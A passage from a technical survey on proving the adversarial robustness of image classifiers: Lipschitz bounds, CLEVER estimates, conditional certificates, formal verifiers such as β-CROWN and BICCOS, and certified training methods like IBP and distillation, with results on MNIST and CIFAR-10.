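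They also add a penalty meant to make the remaining ReLUs more decided. The slope of the line that bounds an undecided ReLU from above lies between 0 and 1, and the penalty is supposed to push it towards either end. (The printed formula, 1 − tanh(2(1 − s)²) for a slope of s, is smallest at 0 and largest at 1, so as written it would only push ReLUs towards being off.)

Lemma 2 in their theoretical explanation states that replacing an undecided ReLU with a line of slope at most 1 never increases the local Lipschitz constant. This is false, and the cancelling network is a counterexample. On an interval around −1, both of the network's ReLUs are undecided and its local Lipschitz constant is 0. If one ReLU is replaced with a flat line, the other is no longer cancelled and the constant rises to 1.

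The lemma is closer to being true for a computed bound. In a network with one hidden layer, a method like FastLip already allows an undecided ReLU to have any slope from 0 to 1, so fixing the slope at one value in that range cannot raise the bound. Grafting can therefore make a network easier to certify without making it smoother.

Han and Kim tested the method on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 with networks of up to about 17 million parameters. They report that grafting lowered the local ℓ∞ constant to about the level of networks from certified training and raised certified robustness. This shows that proofs can work on networks of realistic size derived from AT. But the CIFAR-10 radius was 2/255, a quarter of the usual one, and grafting had changed the networks that AT produced.

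### CIFAR-10 at the usual radius

Nobody seems to have published a proved local Lipschitz bound that is small enough to be useful for an unmodified AT or TRADES network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The norms of the layers give a sound bound for any standard network of this kind, but it is far too high to certify anything.

A bound would have to be fairly tight to be useful. To certify a label at 8/255, a bound on the Lipschitz constant of the logit differences must be less than about 32 times the margin, or 32 for an image with a margin of 1. Yang and colleagues found an average of 13.05 by search for TRADES with β = 6. If the true constant were close to that, the bound could be at most about 2.4 times the true constant. FastLip's bound was 1.6 times the true constant on the MNIST network with 60 hidden neurons, but almost five times on the synthetic networks, which were hardly any larger.

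## Certificates computed from estimated constants

Some researchers who lack a useful proved Lipschitz constant have put an estimate into the certificate formula instead. This gives a conditional certificate, a radius that is safe if the true constant is no larger than the estimate. The condition is easy to overlook because the formula produces a radius even when the condition fails.

### The CLEVER score

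*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposed CLEVER for networks too large to verify formally. For an image and a wrong class, let g be the predicted class's logit minus the wrong class's logit. CLEVER draws 500 batches of 1,024 random points from a ball around the image, computes the gradient of g at each point, and keeps the largest gradient norm in each batch.

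The largest of these 500 values is only a lower bound on the true constant, so CLEVER extrapolates beyond it using extreme value theory. If the maximum of many independent samples, suitably rescaled, settles into a fixed distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Only the reverse Weibull family has a finite upper end. The probability that a maximum is below y is then

exp( −((a − y)/b)^c ) for y < a.

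Weng and colleagues fit a, b and c to the 500 maxima and use the endpoint a as the Lipschitz constant. Their score is the radius given by the margin certificate when a replaces L, either for one target class or for all the wrong classes.

The fit passed a statistical test for nearly every image, but the test covers only the gradients that were sampled. If the steep gradients fill a billionth of the ball, 512,000 samples have about one chance in 2,000 of hitting them, and the fit can look just as good without them. Uniform samples also fall mostly too far from the image. Nearly all the volume of a ball in 3,072 dimensions lies within 1% of its surface, so with the radius of 5 that Weng and colleagues used, the samples are about 5 away from the image, while attacks changed the labels of their CIFAR-10 networks at average ℓ2 distances below 0.3.

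Weng and colleagues' own results include images for which the CLEVER score is not a valid lower bound. On Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, the score was larger than a successful ℓ2 perturbation for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class. They note that the excess was fairly small. It was larger on a CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, where the average score was 0.599 but an attack needed an average perturbation of 0.262 when the target was the second most likely class. Jordan and Dimakis's exact calculations also showed that CLEVER's estimated constant can be too low or too high.

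### Goodfellow's objection and the reply

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". As a counterexample, he put a staircase function in front of a network, rounding each pixel value up to the next of 255 levels. The images barely change, so the network is as easy to fool as before. But the staircase is flat between its steps, so every sampled gradient is zero and CLEVER gives the network an extremely high robustness score.

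CLEVER is meant only for Lipschitz functions, and a function with jumps is not Lipschitz, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep ramp. As the ramps get narrower, the chance that any sample lands on one tends to zero.

For CLEVER to miss the ramps on a whole image, they would have to be extremely narrow. With 3,072 pixel values and 512,000 samples, it has about 1.6 billion chances to land on one. If the ramps took up a fifth of each step, as in Goodfellow's illustration, every sample would hit hundreds of them, and their steep slopes would, if anything, raise the estimated constant. The example proves that no fixed number of samples is always enough, but it doesn't prove that trained networks behave this way.

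Goodfellow's practical concern was numerical error. A computer can round a very small gradient to zero, and CLEVER gives no warning when this happens. Someone who gets a high score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (*On Extensions of CLEVER*, 2018) replied that CLEVER works on logits, which avoids softmax saturation, and that random sampling is likely to escape small regions of masked gradients. They also described CLEVER as a tool for designers who know how their network processes its input. A designer who has added a staircase function can compute gradients as if it were absent, as Athalye and colleagues did when attacking defences.

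They tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network with two input transformations, JPEG compression and a reduction from 8 to 3 bits per colour channel. With random target classes, the average score was 0.356 without a transformation, 0.278 with JPEG compression and 0.262 with fewer bits, so the transformations no longer made the network look more robust.

This deals with masking that the designer knows about, which Goodfellow had already conceded might be fixable. It does not help with the unstable TRADES runs, where the masking comes from the trained weights and there is no separate layer to bypass. The main objection also still applies, because the constant is still an estimate.

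The reply also introduced a second score for networks with smooth activations. If γ is the margin, b the gradient norm at the image and a the largest curvature in the ball, the safe radius is

( −b + √(b² + 2aγ) ) / a.

The theorem is valid and b is easy to compute, but a again comes from sampling. The unproved quantity is now the curvature instead of the gradient. On a small CIFAR-10 network with the least likely class as the target, the two scores averaged 0.057 and 0.051. Their agreement is weak evidence that either score is correct, because both depend on random samples from the ball.

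### An estimate inside a certifier

Some certification software also uses estimated constants. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined a certifier by Leino and colleagues that multiplies the norms of a network's layers. The product of the true norms is a sound bound, but the certifier estimates each norm by the power method, which approaches the true value from below.

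The error was tiny in ordinary use. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement certifier that has a machine-checked proof and approaches each norm from above. On an MNIST network at an ℓ2 radius of 0.3, it certified 95.74% of test images, compared with 95.76% for the original.

The original could also fail badly. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next, which left its true Lipschitz constant essentially unchanged. A bug in the power-method code then produced constants that were far too small. The certifier reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58, but Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the certified images. Rounding caused a similar failure in networks with very small weights, whose constants were computed as zero, much as Goodfellow had warned.

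### A certificate for a mixed classifier

Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, applied a conditional certificate to AT and TRADES networks. They wanted to combine the clean accuracy of an ordinary network with the robustness of an adversarially trained one. Their mixed classifier takes a weighted average of the two networks' probabilities,

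(1 − α) · p_ordinary(x) + α · p_robust(x),

and returns the class with the highest result. On CIFAR-10, a mixture of an ordinary network and the original TRADES network reached about 92.5% clean accuracy and 50% under PGD. The TRADES network alone has 84.92% and 56.61%.

Suppose the robust network has weight α = 0.8 in the mixture. At worst, an attacker makes the ordinary network give a probability of 1 to a wrong class and 0 to the class that the robust network predicts. This contributes a lead of 0.2 for the wrong class to the weighted average. The robust network offsets this if its gap between the two classes is at least 0.25, because 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. In general, for α of at least ½, the mixture keeps the robust network's label throughout a ball if the robust network's gap is at least (1 − α)/α everywhere in it (Lemma 3.2).

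The lemma requires no assumptions about the ordinary network, which can change the mixed output only by a limited amount because its probabilities stay between 0 and 1. This is one reason Bai and colleagues mix probabilities instead of logits. Logits are unbounded, so an attacked logit from the ordinary network could outweigh the robust network's answer.

Theorem 3.5 uses Lipschitz constants to guarantee the gap. Let p_y and p_i be the robust network's probabilities for its predicted class and another class, with constants L_y and L_i. The gap shrinks at a rate of at most L_y + L_i, so the mixture keeps its label for perturbations up to

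r = min over i of [ α(p_y − p_i) + α − 1 ] / [ α(L_y + L_i) ].

With α = 0.8, a gap of 0.7 and a constant of 3 for each class, r is 0.36/4.8 = 0.075, well above the usual 8/255 (about 0.031). If the true constants are 7.5, r is 0.36/12 = 0.030 and the condition fails. An attack might still not succeed, but that is no longer proved. Underestimating the constants by a factor of 2.5 is therefore enough to produce a false certificate.

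The theorem is valid. Its premise can be true, for example when randomised smoothing produces a robust network with a known constant, but it is unproved for an AT or TRADES network.

### From global to local constants

The theorem assumes global constants, but Bai and colleagues point out that its proof requires only that, within the ball, the predicted class's probability never falls by more than ε · L_y and no other class's probability rises by more than ε · L_i.

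This relaxation is also valid, but it makes the premise almost the same as the conclusion. The products ε · L_y and ε · L_i now bound the largest fall and the largest rise in the ball. The condition requires the robust network's gap to remain at least (1 − α)/α after both changes, which already implies that the robust network keeps its label. The theorem therefore transfers robustness from one network to the mixture, but the first network's robustness still needs a separate proof.

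Bai and colleagues support the premise by citing Yang and colleagues, who found that many AT and TRADES networks are locally Lipschitz. Those measurements came from a search, so they don't give an upper bound on any Lipschitz constant.

Bai and colleagues describe their assumptions as "realistic and (approximately) verifiable" for many empirically robust models, and write that "an estimation can be performed" for robust networks without certificates. The conference version, *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off* (2023), likewise suggests estimating the gap with strong attacks. This wording is fair for a conditional certificate. But they also write that, because empirically robust models often meet the conditions, the results "guarantee that adaptive attacks cannot easily circumvent" their method, which goes too far because estimated conditions do not give a guarantee.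 Brau and colleagues note that even when a network is hard to fool, there may be no way to prove it.

### The estimated values

In Appendix C.3, Bai and colleagues estimate the constants of the TRADES network. They use 20-step PGD to search separately for the largest harmful change in each class's probability, divide by ε, and average over the ten classes and all the test images. The result is 3.986, which means an average change of 0.125 within 8/255. (The signs in the printed formula do not match the stated conditions, so the code presumably differs from it.)

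Searching for each class separately is more thorough than a single joint search, but averaging the results can obscure the two constants the theorem uses, those of the predicted class and its rival. The average can be much smaller than either, because the outputs of most other classes may barely change. An average change of 0.125 over ten classes is a total of 1.25. That total could consist of a fall of 0.625 in the predicted class's output and a rise of 0.625 in one rival's, with no change in the other eight. The two relevant constants would then be about 20 each, five times the reported figure.

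Using 3.986 for every image could therefore certify images that an attack can change. With α = 0.8, the formula would certify any image on which the robust network's gap is above 0.50. If an image has a gap of 0.6 and an attack within 8/255 reverses it, the image's two constants must add up to at least 19. The averages add up to only about 8, so the formula would wrongly certify the image. AutoAttack turns correct answers into wrong ones on about 32% of test images for the original TRADES network, so such cases are quite possible.

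Bai and colleagues add that constants for probabilities are much smaller than the logit constants Yang and colleagues measured. This holds on any one network in the sense that a class's probability can change by at most a quarter of the total change in the logits. But the published figures are not directly comparable, because the 13.05 that Yang and colleagues found for TRADES sums the changes over ten classes, whereas the 3.986 from Bai and colleagues averages them. The corresponding sum is 39.9, although it comes from a different network and separate searches. Smaller constants also do not necessarily give a larger radius, because converting logits to probabilities shrinks the gaps between classes as well.

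### What the estimates are good for

Measuring the gap under attack gives more direct evidence for Lemma 3.2, because it avoids Lipschitz constants. Bai and colleagues did this for a ResNet-18 trained by AT. Among the 40.75% of test images that it still classified correctly under AutoAttack, the average gap was 0.774 and the median 0.933, compared with the 0.25 needed for α = 0.8. The true smallest gap in each ball could be lower than the one measured, but for most of these images it would have to be much lower to fall below 0.25.

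The theory also helps explain why the mixture's accuracy under attack rose from near zero to more than 30% at around α = ½ in the experiments. When α is below ½, no certificate is possible because the ordinary network's output can outweigh the robust network's.

An estimate can also show that the formula cannot certify a radius of ε. If the changes found by a search already give a radius smaller than ε, a sound bound on the same constants cannot give a larger one. Checking this first could save the work of attempting a proof.

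Where the estimate leaves a margin, a proof could make the conditional certificate unconditional without using a Lipschitz constant. For α = 0.8, it would be enough to prove that the robust network's gap stays above 0.25 throughout the ball.

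## Formal verification of adversarially trained networks

A verifier can prove that an image keeps its label without computing a Lipschitz constant. For each wrong class, it computes a lower bound on the correct class's logit minus the wrong class's logit that holds over the whole perturbation ball. If every bound is positive, no allowed perturbation can change the label, but this doesn't prove that the network is smooth within the ball.

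A verifier is sound if it never reports an image as robust when some allowed perturbation changes its label. It is complete if, given unlimited time, it settles every image with either a proof or an adversarial example. An incomplete verifier can fail on an image that is in fact robust. In practice, complete verifiers run under a time limit, and an image stays undecided if the verifier times out before finding either. Undecided images count as failures, so certified accuracy depends partly on the time limit.

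### Four ways to bound a margin

Consider a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which can each take any value from −1 to 1. It has two ReLUs, a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and its margin is

m = 2.5 − a − b.

The smallest possible margin is 0.5, so the label is safe. Verification methods differ in how close to 0.5 they can get.

Interval bounds track the range of each neuron separately. Both ReLUs have inputs between −2 and 2, so their outputs lie between 0 and 2. Subtracting both maxima gives a lower bound of −1.5, so the proof fails. As with the cancelling ReLUs earlier, the method ignores how the two neurons depend on each other, even though this dependence prevents a and b from both being 2.

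Linear relaxation keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. It is exact for a stable ReLU, which stays on or stays off throughout the ball. An unstable ReLU has an input v that ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u. The verifier then allows any output z that satisfies

z ≥ 0, z ≥ v and z ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l).

These inequalities describe a triangle that contains the graph of the ReLU. In the example, the last one becomes z ≤ (v + 2)/2. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both ReLUs have an input of 1, and the relaxation allows each to output 1.5 instead of 1. The lower bound on the margin is −0.5, which is better but still not a proof. A linear programming solver can find the best bound of this kind. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes CROWN, a faster method that carries linear bounds backwards through the network and runs well on graphics processors (GPUs).

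Semidefinite relaxation describes z = ReLU(v) exactly with two inequalities, z ≥ 0 and z ≥ v, and a quadratic equation, z(z − v) = 0. The products make the problem hard to solve, so the relaxation replaces each product of two neurons with a separate variable. It requires only that the matrix of these variables have no negative eigenvalues, which is true of any matrix of actual products. This constraint links neurons that linear relaxation handles one at a time. In the example, the squares of the two ReLU inputs add up to 2(x₁² + x₂²), which is at most 4, so the inputs cannot both be large. The lower bound rises to 2.5 − (1 + √2), or about 0.09, which proves the label.

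Branch and bound splits the problem into cases. In each split, the verifier fixes one unstable ReLU as on in one case and off in the other, then bounds the two cases separately. Three cases are enough for the example:

- If a is off, b is at most 2, so m is at least 0.5.
- If both are on, m = 2.5 − 2x₁, which is at least 0.5.
- If a is on and b is off, m = 2.5 − x₁ − x₂, which is at least 0.5.

This bound is exact. Once the verifier has split every unstable ReLU, each case is linear, so branch and bound with linear programming is complete. But n unstable ReLUs can produce 2ⁿ cases, so the method is practical only if the bounds settle most of them early. Mixed-integer solvers, like the one LipMIP uses, also work by branch and bound.

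### Why adversarially trained networks resist proof

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, used adversarial training at ε = 0.1 to train a small MNIST network with two convolutional layers and one hidden layer of 100 neurons. The network kept 95.04% accuracy under 40-step PGD. They then ran a complete verifier for up to an hour on each of the first 100 test digits. It proved that 19 were robust, showed that 4 were not, and timed out on the other 77. The network had about 1,518 unstable ReLUs per image.

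Adversarial training does little to discourage unstable ReLUs. It lowers the loss on attacked images, and that loss can be low however many ReLUs switch between the original image and the attacked one. Adversarial training does make weights sparser, as Xiao and colleagues point out, and this helps a verifier, but not enough.

As with Lipschitz bounds, the errors grow with depth. Wider ranges in one layer make more ReLUs in the next look unstable and enlarge their triangles. In a simplified version of the MNIST network, interval bounds gave the correct number of unstable ReLUs in the first layer, 1.7% too many in the second, and 70 instead of 32 in the third.

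Xiao and colleagues made the network easier to verify in four steps. They added an ℓ1 penalty on the weights, set tiny weights to zero, and replaced ReLUs that were nearly always on or nearly always off. Finally, they added a penalty of −tanh(1 + l·u) for each ReLU, which is higher when l and u have opposite signs than when they have the same sign. Each row of the table adds one step to the row above.

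| Training | Unstable ReLUs | Clean, % | Under PGD, % | Proved, % | Solving time, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 1,517.9 | 99.17 | 95.04 | 19.00 | 2,970.43 |
| ℓ1 penalty | 505.3 | 99.00 | 95.25 | 82.17 | 21.99 |
| Tiny weights removed | 502.7 | 98.99 | 95.38 | 89.13 | 11.71 |
| ReLUs replaced | 278.2 | 98.94 | 95.12 | 91.58 | 6.43 |
| Stability penalty | 101.0 | 98.68 | 95.13 | 94.33 | 0.49 |

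The last four rows cover all 10,000 test digits, with a limit of two minutes per digit. In the final row, the verifier left about five digits undecided. Accuracy under PGD barely changed from the first row to the last, so networks that look equally robust under attack can differ greatly in how much a verifier can prove about them.

The stability penalty involved a larger trade-off on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It raised the proved accuracy from 7.09% to 20.27%, but clean accuracy fell from 50.69% to 40.45% and accuracy under PGD from 31.28% to 26.78%.

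A complete verifier can also find adversarial examples that an attack missed. At ε = 0.3 on MNIST, the adversarially trained network without the stability penalty had 91.64% accuracy under PGD. The verifier found enough further adversarial examples to show that its true robust accuracy was at most 83.83%, so PGD had overestimated it by at least 7.8 points.

### Proofs for networks not trained for verification

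Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, improved the proof method without changing the training. Standard semidefinite solvers need memory that grows with the fourth power of the number of neurons, which comes to about 10 petabytes for a network with 10,000 neurons. The memory needed by the new solver, SDP-FO, grows only linearly with the number of neurons.

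SDP-FO gives each constraint in the relaxation a multiplier. Any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound, so the solver can improve the bound by taking gradient steps on the multipliers and stop at any time. Each step requires the smallest eigenvalue of a very large matrix, which the Lanczos algorithm estimates using forward and backward passes through the network, without storing the matrix. An estimate could make the final bound invalid, as it did in the certifier that Tobler and colleagues examined, so Dathathri and colleagues computed the eigenvalue for the final bound with a full decomposition. That took about five minutes on a large network, compared with 0.2 seconds for the estimate.

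They tested two convolutional architectures. CNN-A has about 200,000 parameters and 10,000 neurons, and CNN-B has about 2 million parameters and 20,000 neurons. "Mixed" training gives equal weight to the AT loss and the ordinary loss. Accuracies are in per cent. Accuracy under PGD is an upper bound on the accuracy that can be proved.

| Network | Training and radius | Test radius | Clean | Under PGD | Proved, linear | Proved, SDP-FO |
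|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A | AT, 0.1 | 0.1 | 99.1 | 95.2 | 0.4 | 87.8 |
| MNIST, CNN-A | AT, 0.3 | 0.3 | 98.6 | 80.0 | 0.2 | 43.4 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A | mixed, 2.2/255 | 2/255 | 74.2 | 53.0 | 5.8 | 39.6 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | AT, 2.2/255 | 2/255 | 80.3 | 64.0 | 2.2 | 32.8 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | AT, 4.4/255 | 2/255 | 72.0 | 62.0 | 20.4 | 46.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A | AT, 8.8/255 | 8/255 | 46.9 | 30.6 | 3.8 | 18.0 |

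The paper's best-known results are the increases from 1% to 88% on MNIST and from 6% to 40% on CIFAR-10. These are rounded figures for the CNN-A networks at 0.1 and 2/255, and they come from 500 test images. The SDP-FO results at 0.3 and 8/255 come from only 100 images.

Each proof took up to three hours on one GPU. A full test requires a separate proof to rule out each wrong class for each image, and Wang and colleagues estimate the total at 5,400 GPU hours for 200 images.

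On CIFAR-10, the comparison with linear relaxation exaggerates the benefit of the semidefinite method. Wang and colleagues ran CROWN on the same networks and proved 23.5% for the mixed CNN-A and 21.5% for the CNN-B trained at 2.2/255, in about half a second per image. CROWN cannot prove more than a linear programming solver that starts from the same ranges for the hidden neurons, so the solver's 5.8% and 2.2% in the table probably reflect looser starting ranges. But on the MNIST network at ε = 0.3, CROWN proved only 1.0%, so the improvement there comes from the stronger relaxation.

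Training at a larger radius than the test radius also made robustness easier to prove. For CNN-B, doubling the training radius raised proved accuracy by 13 points but lowered accuracy under PGD by 2 points and clean accuracy by 8.

### The same networks under later verifiers

Wang and colleagues returned to linear relaxation and combined it with branch and bound. Plain CROWN does not make full use of a split. In the small example, after a is fixed as off, CROWN's bound still covers x₁ = x₂ = 1, where a is on. Their method, β-CROWN, adds the condition from each split to the bound with an adjustable multiplier. (This β is unrelated to the TRADES weight.) A GPU can bound many cases at once, and β-CROWN averaged 21 seconds per image on the MNIST network at ε = 0.3, compared with more than 20 hours for SDP-FO.

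*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) introduced GCP-CROWN, which adds cutting planes, linear inequalities that the real network always satisfies but that exclude some of the impossible outputs the relaxation allows. In the small example, a + b ≤ 2 would be a cutting plane. A mixed-integer solver looks for cutting planes on CPUs while the GPU works through the cases.

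BICCOS, from *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025), finds cutting planes without such a solver. When it proves a case, it checks whether fewer of the fixed ReLUs would have been enough and, if so, excludes that smaller combination from the remaining cases. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) shrinks the region of inputs left to check by using linear inequalities that the verifier has already computed.

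The table covers seven of Dathathri and colleagues' networks. The MNIST radius is 0.3 and the CIFAR-10 test radius is 2/255. The last column gives the share of images on which no attack succeeded.

| Network | SDP-FO | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | Clip-and-Verify | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A, AT | 43.4 | 70.5 | 72.0 | 75.5 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| CNN-A, AT, 2.2/255 | 39.6 | 44.0 | 48.5 | 49.0 | 48.5 | 50.0 |
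| CNN-A, AT, 4.4/255 | 40.0 | 46.0 | 48.5 | 48.5 | 48.5 | 49.5 |
| CNN-A, mixed, 2.2/255 | 39.6 | 41.5 | 47.5 | 48.5 | 48.0 | 53.0 |
| CNN-A, mixed, 4.4/255 | 47.8 | 50.5 | 55.5 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 57.5 |
| CNN-B, AT, 2.2/255 | 32.8 | 46.5 | 48.5 | 54.5 | 51.5 | 65.0 |
| CNN-B, AT, 4.4/255 | 46.0 | 54.0 | 59.0 | 62.0 | 60.5 | 63.5 |

The later verifiers were run on the same 200 images per network, so one image changes a result by half a percentage point. The SDP-FO figures come from Dathathri and colleagues' samples of 100 or 500 images, but the difference in samples is too small to explain most of the improvement.

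The weights of these networks never changed, so much of the original gap between attack and proof came from the proof methods. The clearest case is the MNIST network, where linear relaxation proved 0.2% in 2020 and a basic version of BICCOS later proved 76.5%, which equals the upper limit. All 200 images are therefore settled, with 153 robust at ε = 0.3 and 47 not robust. This comparison has no newer result for the MNIST network behind the 88% figure, which Dathathri and colleagues tested at ε = 0.1.

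Larger networks and mixed training leave more images undecided. BICCOS leaves 21 of the 200 images undecided for the CNN-B trained at 2.2/255, compared with 2 for the CNN-A trained in the same way. Mixed training gives CNN-A better clean accuracy than AT does, but leaves 9 images undecided.

Small differences between the two newest verifiers, BICCOS and Clip-and-Verify, may come from settings or hardware. For the CNN-B trained at 2.2/255, the BICCOS paper reported a verified accuracy of 54.5%, but BICCOS reached 51.0% in the *Clip-and-Verify* experiments. Clip-and-Verify's own result is above 51.0% but not above 54.5%.

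### How far the proofs scale

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) tests verifiers on much larger networks. According to the BICCOS paper, the networks in the competition's CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet benchmarks have 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters, too many for GCP-CROWN's mixed-integer solver to help. On the 2024 versions, Clip-and-Verify combined with BICCOS proved 131 of the 168 CIFAR-100 problems that might be provable, and 144 of 157 for Tiny ImageNet. PyRAT, a competing verifier, proved 68 for CIFAR-100 and 49 for Tiny ImageNet.

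A large number of parameters therefore does not rule out a proof. But the competition compares verifiers, not training methods, and its scores are not certified accuracies. The benchmark's designers chose the network, image and set of allowed perturbations for each problem. In the CIFAR-10 ResNet benchmark, for example, all 72 problems might be provable, which would be very unlikely for a random sample of test images. So these results are weak evidence of how much of an AT network's accuracy a verifier could prove at 8/255.

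Difficulty depends more on the number of unstable ReLUs, which tends to grow with the radius and the size of the network. Xiao and colleagues also trained a larger MNIST network with the stability penalty at ε = 0.3. It was slightly more accurate under PGD than the small network, but the verifier proved 59.60% within the time limit, compared with 80.68% for the small one. Dathathri and colleagues found that the gap between SDP-FO and PGD also grew with network size. Other architectures bring further difficulties. Clip-and-Verify proved 61% of the problems for a vision transformer with only 76,000 parameters, although no attack had succeeded on any of them.

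The networks that lead the attack benchmarks are much larger than these and are usually tested at a larger radius. Even a ResNet-18 has at least 25 times as many ReLUs as CNN-B, and the usual radius of 8/255 is four times the radius at which a tenth of CNN-B's images remain undecided. Nandy, Saha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Bridging the gap between Empirical and Certified Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, note that methods for certifying adversarially trained networks typically do not scale to a ResNet-50 or to ImageNet.

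Nobody seems to have published a useful certified accuracy at ε = 8/255 for the original TRADES network or for the top-ranked networks on RobustBench. The lack of proofs is not evidence that these networks are fragile. For example, linear relaxation proved almost nothing about the MNIST network at ε = 0.3, but later verifiers proved it robust on about three quarters of the images tested.

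## Methods that give guarantees, and their cost

After AT or TRADES, proving that a network is robust requires a separate verifier, which often runs out of time. Methods designed to give guarantees change the training, the layers or the way the network makes predictions. Certified training favours weights that make the network easier to verify. Lipschitz networks limit how much each layer can amplify a change in its input. Randomised smoothing averages a network's predictions over many noisy copies of an image, and this average changes slowly as the image changes, whatever network is used.

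### Training on interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP), which De Palma and colleagues used to prevent the collapse of one-step training, is mainly a way to train provable networks. It pushes a box of possible values through the network. If the box entering a linear layer has centre c and half-widths r, the box leaving it has

centre Wc + b and half-widths |W| r,

where W holds the layer's weights, |W| their absolute values and b the biases. ReLU never decreases, so, as *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) sets out, it is enough to apply it to both ends of each range. The last layer then gives a lower bound m_k on the correct class's logit minus the logit of each wrong class k. Training minimises the cross-entropy that these bounds would produce:

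L_IBP = log( 1 + Σ exp(−m_k) ), summed over the wrong classes.

These methods compute an upper bound on the cross-entropy loss that holds for every perturbation in the ball. If the bound is below log 2, the model is guaranteed to predict the correct label throughout the ball. A low PGD loss does not give this guarantee, because PGD can miss the worst perturbation.

The half-widths depend on absolute weights, so the loss penalizes large weights even where their effects would cancel. This lowers accuracy a lot. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports 67.49% clean accuracy and 55.99% certified accuracy for an IBP network on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. The adversarially trained network in the same comparison has 88.67% clean accuracy.

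Networks trained on linear relaxations do consistently worse than networks trained with interval bound propagation (IBP), even though linear relaxations give tighter bounds. Melis and colleagues cite two explanations: tighter relaxations make the loss less continuous and harder to minimise, and IBP training shapes the weights so that the intervals become tighter.

### Mixing attacks with bounds

Newer methods use the interval bound sparingly. For example, the two-input network from the discussion of verifiers has inputs between −1 and 1 and a margin of 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The smallest margin is 0.5, which an attack can find at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, but the interval bound is −1.5.

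SABR computes intervals only on a small box around the attacked point. With a box of half-width 0.1 centred on (0.9, 0), both ReLUs have inputs between 0.7 and 1.1, so the bound is 2.5 − 1.1 − 1.1 = 0.3. CC-IBP keeps the full box but averages the attacked margin with the interval bound. With a weight α of 0.1 on the bound, this also gives 0.3. MTL-IBP averages the losses instead:

(1 − α) · L_attack + α · L_IBP.

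In CC-IBP and MTL-IBP, α = 0 gives adversarial training and α = 1 gives pure IBP. In the example, the loss under attack is 0.47, the IBP loss is 1.70, and their weighted average at α = 0.1 is 0.60.

None of these mixtures is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low training loss no longer proves robustness. A branch-and-bound verifier must prove it after training, and the interval term helps produce a network on which that verifier can succeed.

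At 2/255 the mixtures improved greatly on IBP. MTL-IBP reached 78.82% clean and 64.41% certified accuracy, about 11 and 8 points higher. At 8/255 it raised clean accuracy from 48.51% to 54.28%, but certified accuracy only from 35.28% to 35.41%.

### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Two papers from 2026 use an adversarially trained network to improve a certified one. Both use distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. The teacher and student have the same seven-layer architecture.

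De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, introduced CC-Dist, which compares features, the values that enter the last layer. It adds to the CC-IBP loss a multiple of

Σ max{ (low_i − t_i)², (high_i − t_i)² }.

Here t_i is the teacher's i-th feature on the clean image, and low_i and high_i are the ends of a range for the student's i-th feature. As α increases, this range grows from the feature's value at the attacked image to the full interval. The penalty therefore pulls the whole range towards the teacher's value.

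Over six runs at 2/255, CC-Dist raised clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59%, accuracy under AutoAttack from 69.03% to 70.62%, and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255, only the gain in clean accuracy, from 54.13% to 55.18%, exceeded the variation between runs.

AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, compares predictions instead:

(1 − α) · KL( p_teacher(x) ‖ p_student(x′) ) + α · L_IBP,

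where x′ is an image that PGD finds by attacking the student. The first term resembles the TRADES penalty, with the teacher's prediction in place of the network's own. It also gives the logits a finite target. Cross-entropy on the correct label keeps falling as the margin grows, but this KL term is lowest when each gap between the student's logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probabilities. For teacher probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, that gap is 2.2.

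At 2/255, AD-CERT reached a certified accuracy of 65.08%. When Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist with their own teacher and software, AD-CERT was 5.40 points ahead. But their CC-Dist network reached only 59.80%, compared with the 64.43% that De Palma reports, so most of that lead probably comes from their training setup. AD-CERT is half a point ahead of De Palma's published network but has lower clean accuracy.

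A verifier can prove little about networks trained with AT, as the comparison between teachers and students shows. De Palma ran a verifier for up to ten minutes per image on the first 500 test images, and the last column gives the share it verified.

| Radius | Network | Clean, % | AutoAttack, % | Proved, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | teacher, AT | 88.23 | 73.26 | 1.2 |
| 2/255 | student, CC-Dist | 81.55 | 70.71 | 64.4 |
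| 8/255 | teacher, AT | 78.16 | 41.62 | 0.0 |
| 8/255 | student, CC-Dist | 55.13 | 36.80 | 35.8 |

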